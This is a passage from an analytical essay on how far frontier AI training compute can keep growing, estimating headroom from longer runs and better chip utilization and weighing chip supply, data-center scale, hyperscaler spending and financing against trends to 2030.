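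Each chip did about 450 TFLOP/s of useful work, the same as without the new system for handling failures. If the run used 16-bit arithmetic, that is an MFU of 45 percent, slightly better than the 41 percent Llama 3 achieved on a sixth as many chips. If it used 8-bit arithmetic, MFU was 23 percent. Spreading a run over nearby buildings therefore doesn't seem to reduce efficiency much, at least for a dense model when nothing is broken.

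The test's figures give an idea of what sites hundreds of kilometers apart would need, though they are not direct evidence about such sites. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber, which hardly matters when a step takes 20 seconds. The amount of data is a bigger problem. If the model has three trillion parameters and the groups exchange 16-bit numbers, each group receives about 11 trillion bytes per step. That averages 550 billion bytes a second, which is a lot for a long-distance connection, although it is only a little over a thousandth of what the group's chips can handle together.

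Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's growth assumptions, a run with a thousand times the compute would have 32 times as many parameters to exchange and a tenth of the time per step. Each group would therefore need about 320 times as much bandwidth.

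## How much compute the two factors can still add

A developer whose run length and chip utilization match those of a well-run frontier model would get about four times as much training compute from the same chips by raising both to their ceilings. That is roughly one year of growth at the rate since 2018. Developers with shorter or less efficient runs would gain much more, and those already near the ceilings would gain almost nothing.

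### The main case

This estimate starts from a run of 3.5 months at 40 percent MFU and 90 percent goodput. The length is in the middle of outside estimates for the largest recent runs. The utilization is close to that of Llama 3 405B, for which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an MFU of 38 to 43 percent and more than 90 percent effective training time.

For the ceilings, take nine months, 60 percent MFU and 97 percent goodput, which is the best that Wan and colleagues report for ByteDance's 9,600-chip job. The headrooms are:

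**duration: 9 / 3.5 = 2.57**

**MFU: 60 / 40 = 1.50**

**goodput: 97 / 90 = 1.08**

MFU and goodput together give 1.50 × 1.08 = 1.62, which raises overall utilization from 36 to 58 percent. Multiplying by the headroom in duration gives 2.57 × 1.62, or 4.2 times the compute. To convert a multiplier into years of growth, divide logarithms:

**years = ln(multiplier) / ln(growth per year)**

Longer runs and better chip utilization can together add as much compute as one year of growth at the 4.2x a year that Epoch AI measured. That gain would probably take longer than a year to arrive, though. If runs lengthen 1.4x a year, going from 3.5 to nine months takes 2.8 years. If utilization improves 1.1x a year, as in Epoch AI's small sample, a 1.62x increase takes five years.

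The 60 percent ceiling is generous. Large dense runs have reached about 55 percent, and 30 to 45 percent is more realistic for mixture-of-experts models. With a ceiling of 45 percent, the total falls from 4.2x to 3.1x. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* mentions an MFU of around 50 percent for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 H100s, but with sequences of at least 16,000 tokens, where attention makes up more of the work. At that length, even the heavily optimized attention core reached only 53 to 65 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak, so a whole run is unlikely to average much more than 60 percent on such chips.

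Ceramic, which sells training software, says it has demonstrated more than 80 percent MFU on Nvidia B200s (Costello 2026, *xAI and 10X Training*). The test trained a model with 8 billion parameters on only eight chips, which avoids nearly all the losses of a large cluster. If a frontier run could match that utilization, the main case would rise to 5.5x.

The remaining gain depends as much on how long frontier runs already are as on the ceilings. Outside estimates put them at three to four months, which leaves a total gain of 4.9x at three months or 3.6x at four. If runs have instead followed Emberson and Edelman's trend line to about 7.5 months, only 1.9x remains, which is less than half a year of growth at 4.2x per year.

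### Developers with less or more to gain

The next table applies the same ceilings to three starting points. The middle column shows a hypothetical run that is already long and well tuned. The last column uses Beam's averages over its whole pretraining run.

| | Main case | Near the ceilings | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 3.5 months | 8 months | 21.9 days |
| MFU | 40% | 55% | 18% |
| Goodput | 90% | 95% | 77% |
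| Gain from duration | 2.57x | 1.13x | 12.5x |
| Gain from MFU | 1.50x | 1.09x | 3.33x |
| Gain from goodput | 1.08x | 1.02x | 1.26x |
| **Combined gain** | **4.2x** | **1.25x** | **53x** |
| Years of growth at 3x | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of growth at 4x | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Years of growth at 5x | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

No developer has published a run with all three values in the middle column, but each value is plausible by itself. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center came close on length. Its *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimated that pretraining a 40-billion-parameter model, then still under way, would take about 215 days, not counting some delays from hardware failures. A nine-month run would be only 27 percent longer. Salamandra was far from the frontier, so it is an exception to the pattern of small developers stopping after a few weeks.

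Most of Beam's fiftyfold gain would come from training longer. If Reflection kept the 21 percent MFU and 92.3 percent goodput it had reached by the end of Beam's run, training for nine months would still give it 17 times as much compute. Beam's averages imply an overall utilization of 14 percent. Counting the operations the model needed gives 13 percent, which raises the gain to 57x.

Using the whole fiftyfold gain would be hard. Even if Reflection divided the extra compute evenly between a larger model and more text, it would need about 170 trillion tokens, more than 12 times the 13.7 trillion unique tokens that the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists. With both factors at their ceilings, Beam's 6,144 chips would still deliver only about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than 40 percent of what xAI is estimated to have used for Grok 4. Beam has so much headroom partly because it is a small run, and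 longer training and better chip utilization alone can't bring a small run up to frontier scale.

Large clusters can also have low utilization. The Information, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, reported that xAI's MFU had recently been around 11 percent across about 500,000 Nvidia chips. A researcher at a rival told the publication that this was "appallingly low", though most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to pass 40 percent.

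This figure covers a whole fleet and may include chips idle between experiments, so it is closer to overall utilization than to the MFU of one run. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* compares it with 43 percent at Meta and 46 percent at Google, but those numbers match the best published MFU for two single runs, Llama 3 405B in 2024 and PaLM in 2022. If xAI's largest run had an overall utilization of 11 percent and lasted the two months Musk has mentioned for pretraining, its compute could grow about 24x before reaching the main-case ceilings.

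*Mecellem Models* (2026) reports median MFUs of about 19 to 21 percent for Turkish legal models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on clusters of up to 400 H100s. Raising MFU to 60 percent would about triple the compute from the same chips in the same training time.

A "few-fold" gain is therefore a fair estimate for the longest and best-tuned runs, but many other developers could gain more. The frontier's growth depends on the runs that are already largest, and these are not always the most efficient if the xAI report is right.

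### A logical limit and an economic one

Utilization can't exceed 100 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, so the most a developer can gain is one divided by its current overall utilization. At 36 percent, that is 1/0.36, or 2.8x, equal to about eight and a half months of growth at 4.2x a year. At 58 percent, the maximum further gain falls to 1.7x.

This bound can be used to check claims about new software. Musk wrote that SpaceX's new training software could be more than ten times as fast as JAX for large runs. Better utilization can speed up a run at 11 percent MFU by at most 9.1x. Costello infers that Musk's existing software must run below 8 percent. The new software might instead use a smaller number format. The extra speed would then belong to the peak-speed factor, and adding it to utilization as well would count it twice.

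Duration has no such limit, since a developer can physically keep a run going for three years. The nine-month ceiling is an economic estimate that depends on how quickly chips and methods improve. Across Epoch AI's interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, the main case gives 2.8 to 6.6 times as much compute. If training compute grows 4.2x a year, those gains equal about nine and 16 months of growth.

### Results for other ceilings

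The table below keeps the main case's starting point and varies the ceilings on run length and utilization. A run-length limit of six months is close to the result when budgets also grow, and 12 months is the cap Epoch AI used in its draft on compute scaling. A limit of 36 months would make sense only if methods stopped improving or developers could adopt every improvement during a run. Goodput reaches 97 percent in the rows with MFU ceilings of 50 and 60 percent. The rows with a 100 percent MFU ceiling also have 100 percent goodput, so they show the logical limit.

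| Duration ceiling | MFU ceiling | Combined gain | Years at 3x | Years at 4x | Years at 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 2.3x | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 6 months | 60% | 2.8x | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 6 months | 100% | 4.8x | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 9 months | 50% | 3.5x | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 9 months | 60% | 4.2x | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 9 months | 100% | 7.1x | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 50% | 4.6x | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
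| 12 months | 60% | 5.5x | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 12 months | 100% | 9.5x | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 36 months | 50% | 14x | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 36 months | 60% | 17x | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 36 months | 100% | 29x | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The multipliers differ by a factor of 12, but the years of growth they represent differ far less, because exponential growth quickly matches even a large multiplier. A developer that ran its chips at perfect utilization for three years would gain about two to three years of growth. With run lengths up to 12 months and an MFU ceiling of 50 or 60 percent, the gain is always between six and 19 months.

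How long the remaining headroom lasts also depends on the growth rate used. Epoch AI's draft found that frontier training compute had grown 4.8x a year since 2020, but that it would have grown only 3.2x a year on the same hardware if every run had lasted exactly one year. The 4.8x rate suits the question of how long the recent trend could continue. The 3.2x rate is closer to the growth a developer could expect after runs stop lengthening, and the same headroom lasts longer at that rate.

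The 36-month rows also don't reflect the drawback of waiting three years for the result. Suppose the developer's cluster becomes 2.38 times as fast each year, as Epoch AI's trends for chips and peak speed imply. A three-year run on today's cluster would give 10.3 times as much compute as a 3.5-month run on today's cluster. If the developer instead waited and did a 3.5-month run on its faster cluster, finishing on the same day, it would get 10.5 times as much, with methods 32 months newer. The three-year run would use more FLOP than the later run only if the developer added new chips to it as they arrived.

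### Raw and effective compute

The multipliers so far count FLOP. Effective compute rises much less, because a longer run has to start earlier to finish on the same date. A nine-month run therefore has only 1.35 times the effective compute of a 3.5-month run. Better utilization doesn't require an earlier start, so it still contributes its full 1.62x. Together, the two factors raise effective compute by about 2.2x in the main case. Most of that gain comes from utilization, although duration contributes more of the gain in FLOP.

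If raw compute grows 4.2x a year and methods improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 12.6x a year. A gain of 2.2x is worth less than four months of progress at that rate, compared with one year based on the raw figure. A developer that already has its chips under contract does slightly better, with an effective gain of 2.5x, because by starting early it gives up newer methods but not newer hardware.

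The hypothetical run near the ceilings would gain 11 percent in effective compute rather than 25 percent, almost all of it from better utilization, because a ninth month adds almost nothing. A 36-month run with methods frozen at the start would have less than a quarter of the effective compute of a 3.5-month run.

Grok 4's training compute may have improved the model less than expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained it on more data than any other model, yet it didn't seem much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. This evidence is only suggestive, because those rivals haven't published how much compute they used.

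Extra FLOP from higher utilization can also be less useful than they appear. Costello warns that the easiest way to raise MFU is to increase the batch size, even beyond the point where the model benefits. Costello says Meta trained Llama 3 with batches of up to 64 million tokens and wasted 95 percent of the compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 16 million tokens for the 405B model, so Costello's estimate of the waste is doubtful, but the warning about batch size is sound.

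### When utilization falls

A developer's next run may not use its chips better than the last. When Meta doubled the cluster for Llama 3 405B from 8,192 to 16,384 chips and kept the batch at 16 million tokens, each chip's useful speed fell from 430 to 400 TFLOP/s. The utilization multiplier was therefore 0.93, and doubling the chips increased the cluster's total speed by a factor of only 1.86.

MFU and goodput can also conflict. Wan and colleagues describe a job on 1,000 chips that ByteDance restarted repeatedly, for 28 runs in ten days. MFU rose partly because engineers stopped the job to install faster software, but each of those stops lowered goodput. To reach the ceiling on both, a developer has to do most of its tuning before the run begins.

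In the main case, a fall in overall utilization from 36 to 14 percent would cancel the gain from extending the run to nine months. Reflection got 14 percent in Beam's pretraining, on newer chips than Meta's. Utilization was lower in Beam's midtraining, where MFU times goodput comes to 11 percent in the first stage and 7 percent in the second, not counting the attention core.

Reinforcement learning could have the largest effect. Suppose a developer pretrains a model for 3.5 months at 40 percent MFU, then runs reinforcement learning on the same chips for another 3.5 months at 4 percent MFU, the figure from the earlier illustration for a model like Beam. Training time doubles, but average MFU falls to 22 percent, or 0.55 times the pretraining level. If goodput is unchanged, the developer gets only 10 percent more FLOP than from pretraining alone, which is less than a month of growth at 4x a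 year.

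## What chips and spending would have to supply

Once runs stop getting longer and utilization stops improving, training compute can grow only as fast as the combined peak speed of the chips in a run. The leading AI companies are raising their spending fast enough to keep training compute on its recent trend, but the world's supply of computing power is growing more slowly than that trend. They can therefore stay on trend only by taking a growing share of the world's chips, which they can't do indefinitely.

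### The growth rates needed

For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI found that training compute grew about 4.2x a year and the peak speed of each chip 1.41x. If duration and utilization stay flat, the number of chips has to supply the rest:

**growth in chips = 4.2 / 1.41 ≈ 3.0x a year**

The number of chips has historically grown 1.69x a year. Growth of 3.0x a year would probably not be enough, because utilization tends to fall as clusters grow. If each doubling of a cluster's size raised its useful speed only 1.86x, as happened with Llama 3, the number of chips would have to grow 3.4x a year.

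The cost depends on price-performance rather than peak speed, because a faster chip may also cost more. If price-performance improves 1.35x a year, the rate Epoch AI used to estimate the longest worthwhile run, hardware spending has to grow 4.2/1.35, or 3.1x a year. At the newer estimate of 1.49x, spending has to grow 2.8x a year.

The next table shows the result if price-performance grows 1.35x. It starts from a $10 billion cluster because Epoch AI estimates that the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cost nearly that much.

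| | Compute per year | Chips per year | Hardware cost per year | Cost of the cluster after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps its pace | 4.2x | 3.0x | 3.1x | $2.9 trillion |
| Chip count keeps its pace | 2.4x | 1.7x | 1.8x | $170 billion |
| Chip count stays the same | 1.4x | 1.0x | 1.04x | $12 billion |

If developers keep adding chips at the old rate, training compute grows 2.4x a year, and a hundredfold increase takes 5.3 years instead of 3.2.

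Even in the top row, faster chips supply about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If growth is instead divided between spending and price-performance, higher spending supplies 72 to 79 percent and better price-performance the rest. Faster chips account for 40 percent of the growth in the middle row, so the claim that growth must come almost entirely from more chips gets weaker as growth slows. A developer with a flat budget could still buy 35 to 49 percent more computing power each year.

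### Chips, computing power and dollars

Reports of AI's expansion mix up these three quantities, which grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. The total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were also faster.

To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

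The table below compares recent trends with the rate each would need for training compute to grow 4.2x a year, if everyone's share of the world's chips stayed the same. Epoch AI measured the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter and of the largest data center. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the figures for the world's stock of chips and for OpenAI's, and calls its estimates for individual developers tentative. *AI scaling* gives the two companies' spending. The last row, which Epoch AI took from financial filings, is the capital expenditure (capex) of five "hyperscalers", the companies that build the most data centers: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

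| What is growing | Unit | Growth per year | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide | Computing power | 2.5x | 4.2x |
| World's stock of AI chips, 2025 | Computing power | About 3x | 4.2x |
| Largest data center | Computing power | 3.3x | 4.2x |
| OpenAI's chips, 2024 and 2025 | Computing power | About 4x | 4.2x |
| Anthropic's compute spending | Dollars | 4x | 2.8x to 3.1x |
| OpenAI's compute spending | Dollars | 3x | 2.8x to 3.1x |
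| Hyperscalers' capex | Dollars | 1.7x | 2.8x to 3.1x |

Capex is growing 1.7x a year and price-performance 1.49x, so the computing power bought each year grows 2.5x, which matches the growth in chip sales. If chips in general get faster at the same rate as those used for frontier models, the number of chips grows about 1.8x a year, well short of 3.0x.

The world's stock of chips grew faster than sales in 2025 only because sales had surged earlier, growing about 6x in 2023. When the stock has just tripled, two-thirds of it is new chips. If sales then keep growing 2.5x a year and nobody retires old chips, the stock grows 2.7x in the next year and 2.6x in the year after. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

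Only the spending of the two leading developers is growing about as fast as it needs to, or faster. But this money also pays for research and for serving customers, and rising chip rental prices reduce how much computing it buys. If prices rise by about 30 percent, as they did in early 2026, a budget four times as large pays for only 3.1 times as many hours on the same chips.

### The largest data centers

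A bigger training run needs a bigger cluster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had grown 2.5x a year, doubling every nine months, because their owners used more chips and better ones. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This trend is based on ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and dates to reflect the uncertainty, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year.

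Part of this growth comes from more efficient chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for electric power at one site has doubled every ten months, which is 2.3x a year. Computing power per watt must therefore have risen about 1.4x a year.

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was the largest site in November 2026, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be 37 times the capacity of Colossus 1 in September 2024, or growth of 3.0x a year. Growth of 4.2x a year would require a site of about 12 million by then. Epoch AI reviewed the known projects and concluded that the largest site's capacity is unlikely to grow faster than its present trend through 2028.

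A developer can get around this by connecting several sites, although it's harder to keep a run efficient over long-distance links. Epoch AI notes that some companies have done this, but not yet at the frontier. The largest site also isn't necessarily the largest training cluster, since its owner may divide it among many jobs.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

The most important thing "more chips" leaves out is that the chips needn't be new. A developer can move them from other work to its largest run, or outbid other companies for them. The computing power behind a run is:

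**world capacity × developer's share of it × share of the developer's chips in the run**

Both shares have room to grow. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 20 to 30 percent of the computing power then in operation. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many chips had yet to be installed. Including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, the total was probably still under half. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, image and video models and much else.

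Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier training run uses about 2.5 percent of the world's installed capacity while it lasts. A developer with 10 percent of the world's chips would need a quarter of its chips for such a run.

Suppose this developer can raise its share of the world's chips to 30 percent and the run's share of its own chips to half. The run could then use 15 percent of world capacity, six times as much as before. If world capacity grows 2.5x a year and training compute 4.2x, the run's share must grow 4.2/2.5, or 1.68x a year:

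| Year | World capacity | Run's share of it | Training compute | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.2% | 4.2 | 4.2x |
| 2 | 6.3 | 7.1% | 18 | 4.2x |
| 3 | 16 | 11.9% | 74 | 4.2x |
| 4 | 39 | 15% | 234 | 3.2x |
| 5 | 98 | 15% | 586 | 2.5x |

The shares last about three and a half years, or until mid-2029 counting from the end of 2025. They last 5.3 years if world capacity triples every year, and 2.6 years if capacity grows 2.5x a year and training compute grows 5x. Even a run using every AI chip in the world would reach its limit after 7.1 years.

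The ceilings of 30 and 50 percent are assumptions, but a sixfold gain is more than the 4.2x that longer runs and better utilization offer in the main case. So shares could matter more than either over the next few years.

But several developers can't all do this at once. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives an example in which Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power between them and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. They pass 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent within five. If the world's total grows only 2.5x a year, they reach 80 percent in just under three years.

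Raising the run's share also takes chips from customers and research. An Epoch AI analysis from May 2026, listed in *AI scaling*, found that demand for generated text appears to be growing much faster than capacity to serve it. A company in that position gives up revenue for every chip it moves to training, and it needs that revenue to pay for the next cluster. Epoch AI expected this kind of reallocation to keep training compute growing fivefold for only one or two more years.

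### The time it takes to build

Money can't add chips immediately. The same Epoch AI essay estimates the lead time, from planning a new AI model to deploying it, at different levels of investment:

| Investment in computing | What has to happen | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1 to 2 years |
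| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year to the lead time. This slows growth if investors want to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for the next. If they increase their investment tenfold each time and then wait, a lead time of two years lets spending grow 3.2x (√10) a year, which is just enough to keep compute on trend. With three years it grows 2.2x a year, and with four years 1.8x. The essay estimates that a trillion-dollar cluster, due around 2030 on the trend at the time, would slip to about 2035.

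So far investors haven't waited to fund more computing. The essay estimated that OpenAI's computing budget was growing 2.2x a year, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Construction has also gone fairly quickly. Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, the low end of the essay's range, and xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days.

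Chip factories are harder to speed up, and processors aren't the only parts in short supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Building more processor factories alone would not have produced many more AI chips.

Memory accounts for 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that share, a 20 percent rise in memory prices adds 13 percent to component costs. This makes it hard to assume that price-performance will grow 1.49x a year while memory is scarce.

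### Who pays

Hyperscalers have mostly paid for their data centers out of the cash their businesses generate, but that is becoming impossible. From 2023 to early 2026, their capital spending grew about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow grew 23 percent. Epoch AI projected that capital spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft wouldn't reach it until the third quarter of 2028 if trends continued.

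The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capex in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier. All five companies remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over its useful life. But they now have to fund further growth in capex from savings or outside financing. FactSet (2026) describes the hyperscalers turning to debt, new shares and large leases.

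Lenders have so far been willing to fund AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, which Anthropic leases for five years, and another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers. The essay concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

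The loan terms make that conclusion less reassuring. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centers. Only $4.5 billion of the TPU debt, or 13 percent, has no such backing. It pays 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest backed portion, partly because its holders are also repaid last. Lenders were therefore relying largely on the credit of two established suppliers, which can't guarantee three times as much debt every year.

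Broadcom and its partners nevertheless plan to support more than 20 gigawatts of such projects through 2028. *The finances of AI* gives an up-front cost of $38 billion for a typical gigawatt, or $760 billion for 20 gigawatts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, which would bring the total to $1 trillion.

The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. Its article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three cloud companies that have to raise money without a hyperscaler's cash flow. Both views can be right if money is scarce for most of the industry but not yet for the leading developers.

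Epoch AI (2026) found that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. That is faster than spending would have to grow, but few companies have sustained such a rate for long.

### A forecast from 2022

People have predicted the end of compute growth before. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), considered OpenAI's 2018 finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a growth rate of 11.5x a year.

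At Google's cloud prices, a model on that trend would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By June 2026, it would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser also calculated that by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in the world's data centers for three years. They expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already.

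GPT-3, released in 2020, used less than a fifth of the compute the trend called for. Extending the trend to July 2025 gives a model trained with about a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4.

But growth in training compute slowed less than the report suggested. Lohn and Musser expected progress to depend far more on better algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute. They noted that the price of computing had hardly fallen since 2017 and thought it might rise. Instead, performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold in just over five years, or 4.2x a year.

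The same method works on today's trend. Epoch AI puts US investment in computing infrastructure for AI at 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. If that investment grew 3.1x a year while GDP stayed flat, it would reach 13 percent of GDP in two years and 42 percent in three. So industry-wide spending can't grow that fast for long. As in 2022, though, the calculation gives only the latest date by which growth must slow, and growth can still be fast after that.

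### Growth to 2030 or a slowdown after 2028

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that growth will continue. It assumes by default that existing trends will continue and looks for anything strong enough to stop them. If revenue triples each year, it would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, which could justify the investment. Developers could supplement scarce human text with synthetic data, images and video, and spread large jobs over several sites to reduce the power needed at each. Epoch AI concludes that the largest models of 2030 will probably use 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of writing, on clusters costing about $200 billion. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

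That projection is hard to reconcile with runs that stop getting longer. It has installed capacity growing 2.3x a year, or 64x in five years. A 3.5-month run with 1,000 times the compute would then need 39 percent of the world's chips, up from 2.5 percent. Lengthening the run to nine months would reduce that share to 15 percent.

At recent rates of improvement, $200 billion buys 90 to 150 times the computing power that $10 billion bought five years earlier. The rest of the thousandfold increase would have to come from longer runs, better utilization or a starting cluster that cost much less than $10 billion.

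Growth in training compute could slow once the leading developers have little room left to increase their share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI expects them to reach that point within a few years, after which their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's. To keep the world's total growing 4x a year, the industry would have to more than double its capex annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

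Financial analysts do not expect anything like this. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capex rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and then leveling off. The last column below shows what this would mean for the world's stock of computing power, assuming that spending on AI chips changes in proportion to capex, price-performance grows 1.49x a year and nobody retires old chips.

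| Year | Hyperscalers' capex | Growth in capex | Growth in the world's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $777 billion | 1.9x | 2.9x |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 1.4x | 2.4x |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.1x | 1.9x |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 0.9x | 1.7x |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.1x | 1.6x |

There is some reason to doubt these forecasts. The consensus for 2026 capex rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web, and the flat forecasts for later years may only mean that analysts don't want to guess. Still, to grow 3.1x a year from the 2027 consensus, capex would have to reach about $10 trillion in 2029, and no forecast cited here is close to that.

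A slowdown after 2028 therefore seems more likely than growth of 4.2x a year until the end of the decade, unless AI starts to pay for itself on a scale that changes the whole economy. The slowdown would be gradual. Even with flat capex, the stock of chips keeps growing for years because each year's purchases add to it, and developers that still have room to increase their share of the stock can grow their training compute faster than the stock grows. A developer with no such room left would see its training compute grow about 1.6x in 2030. At that rate, the next hundredfold increase would take almost ten years.
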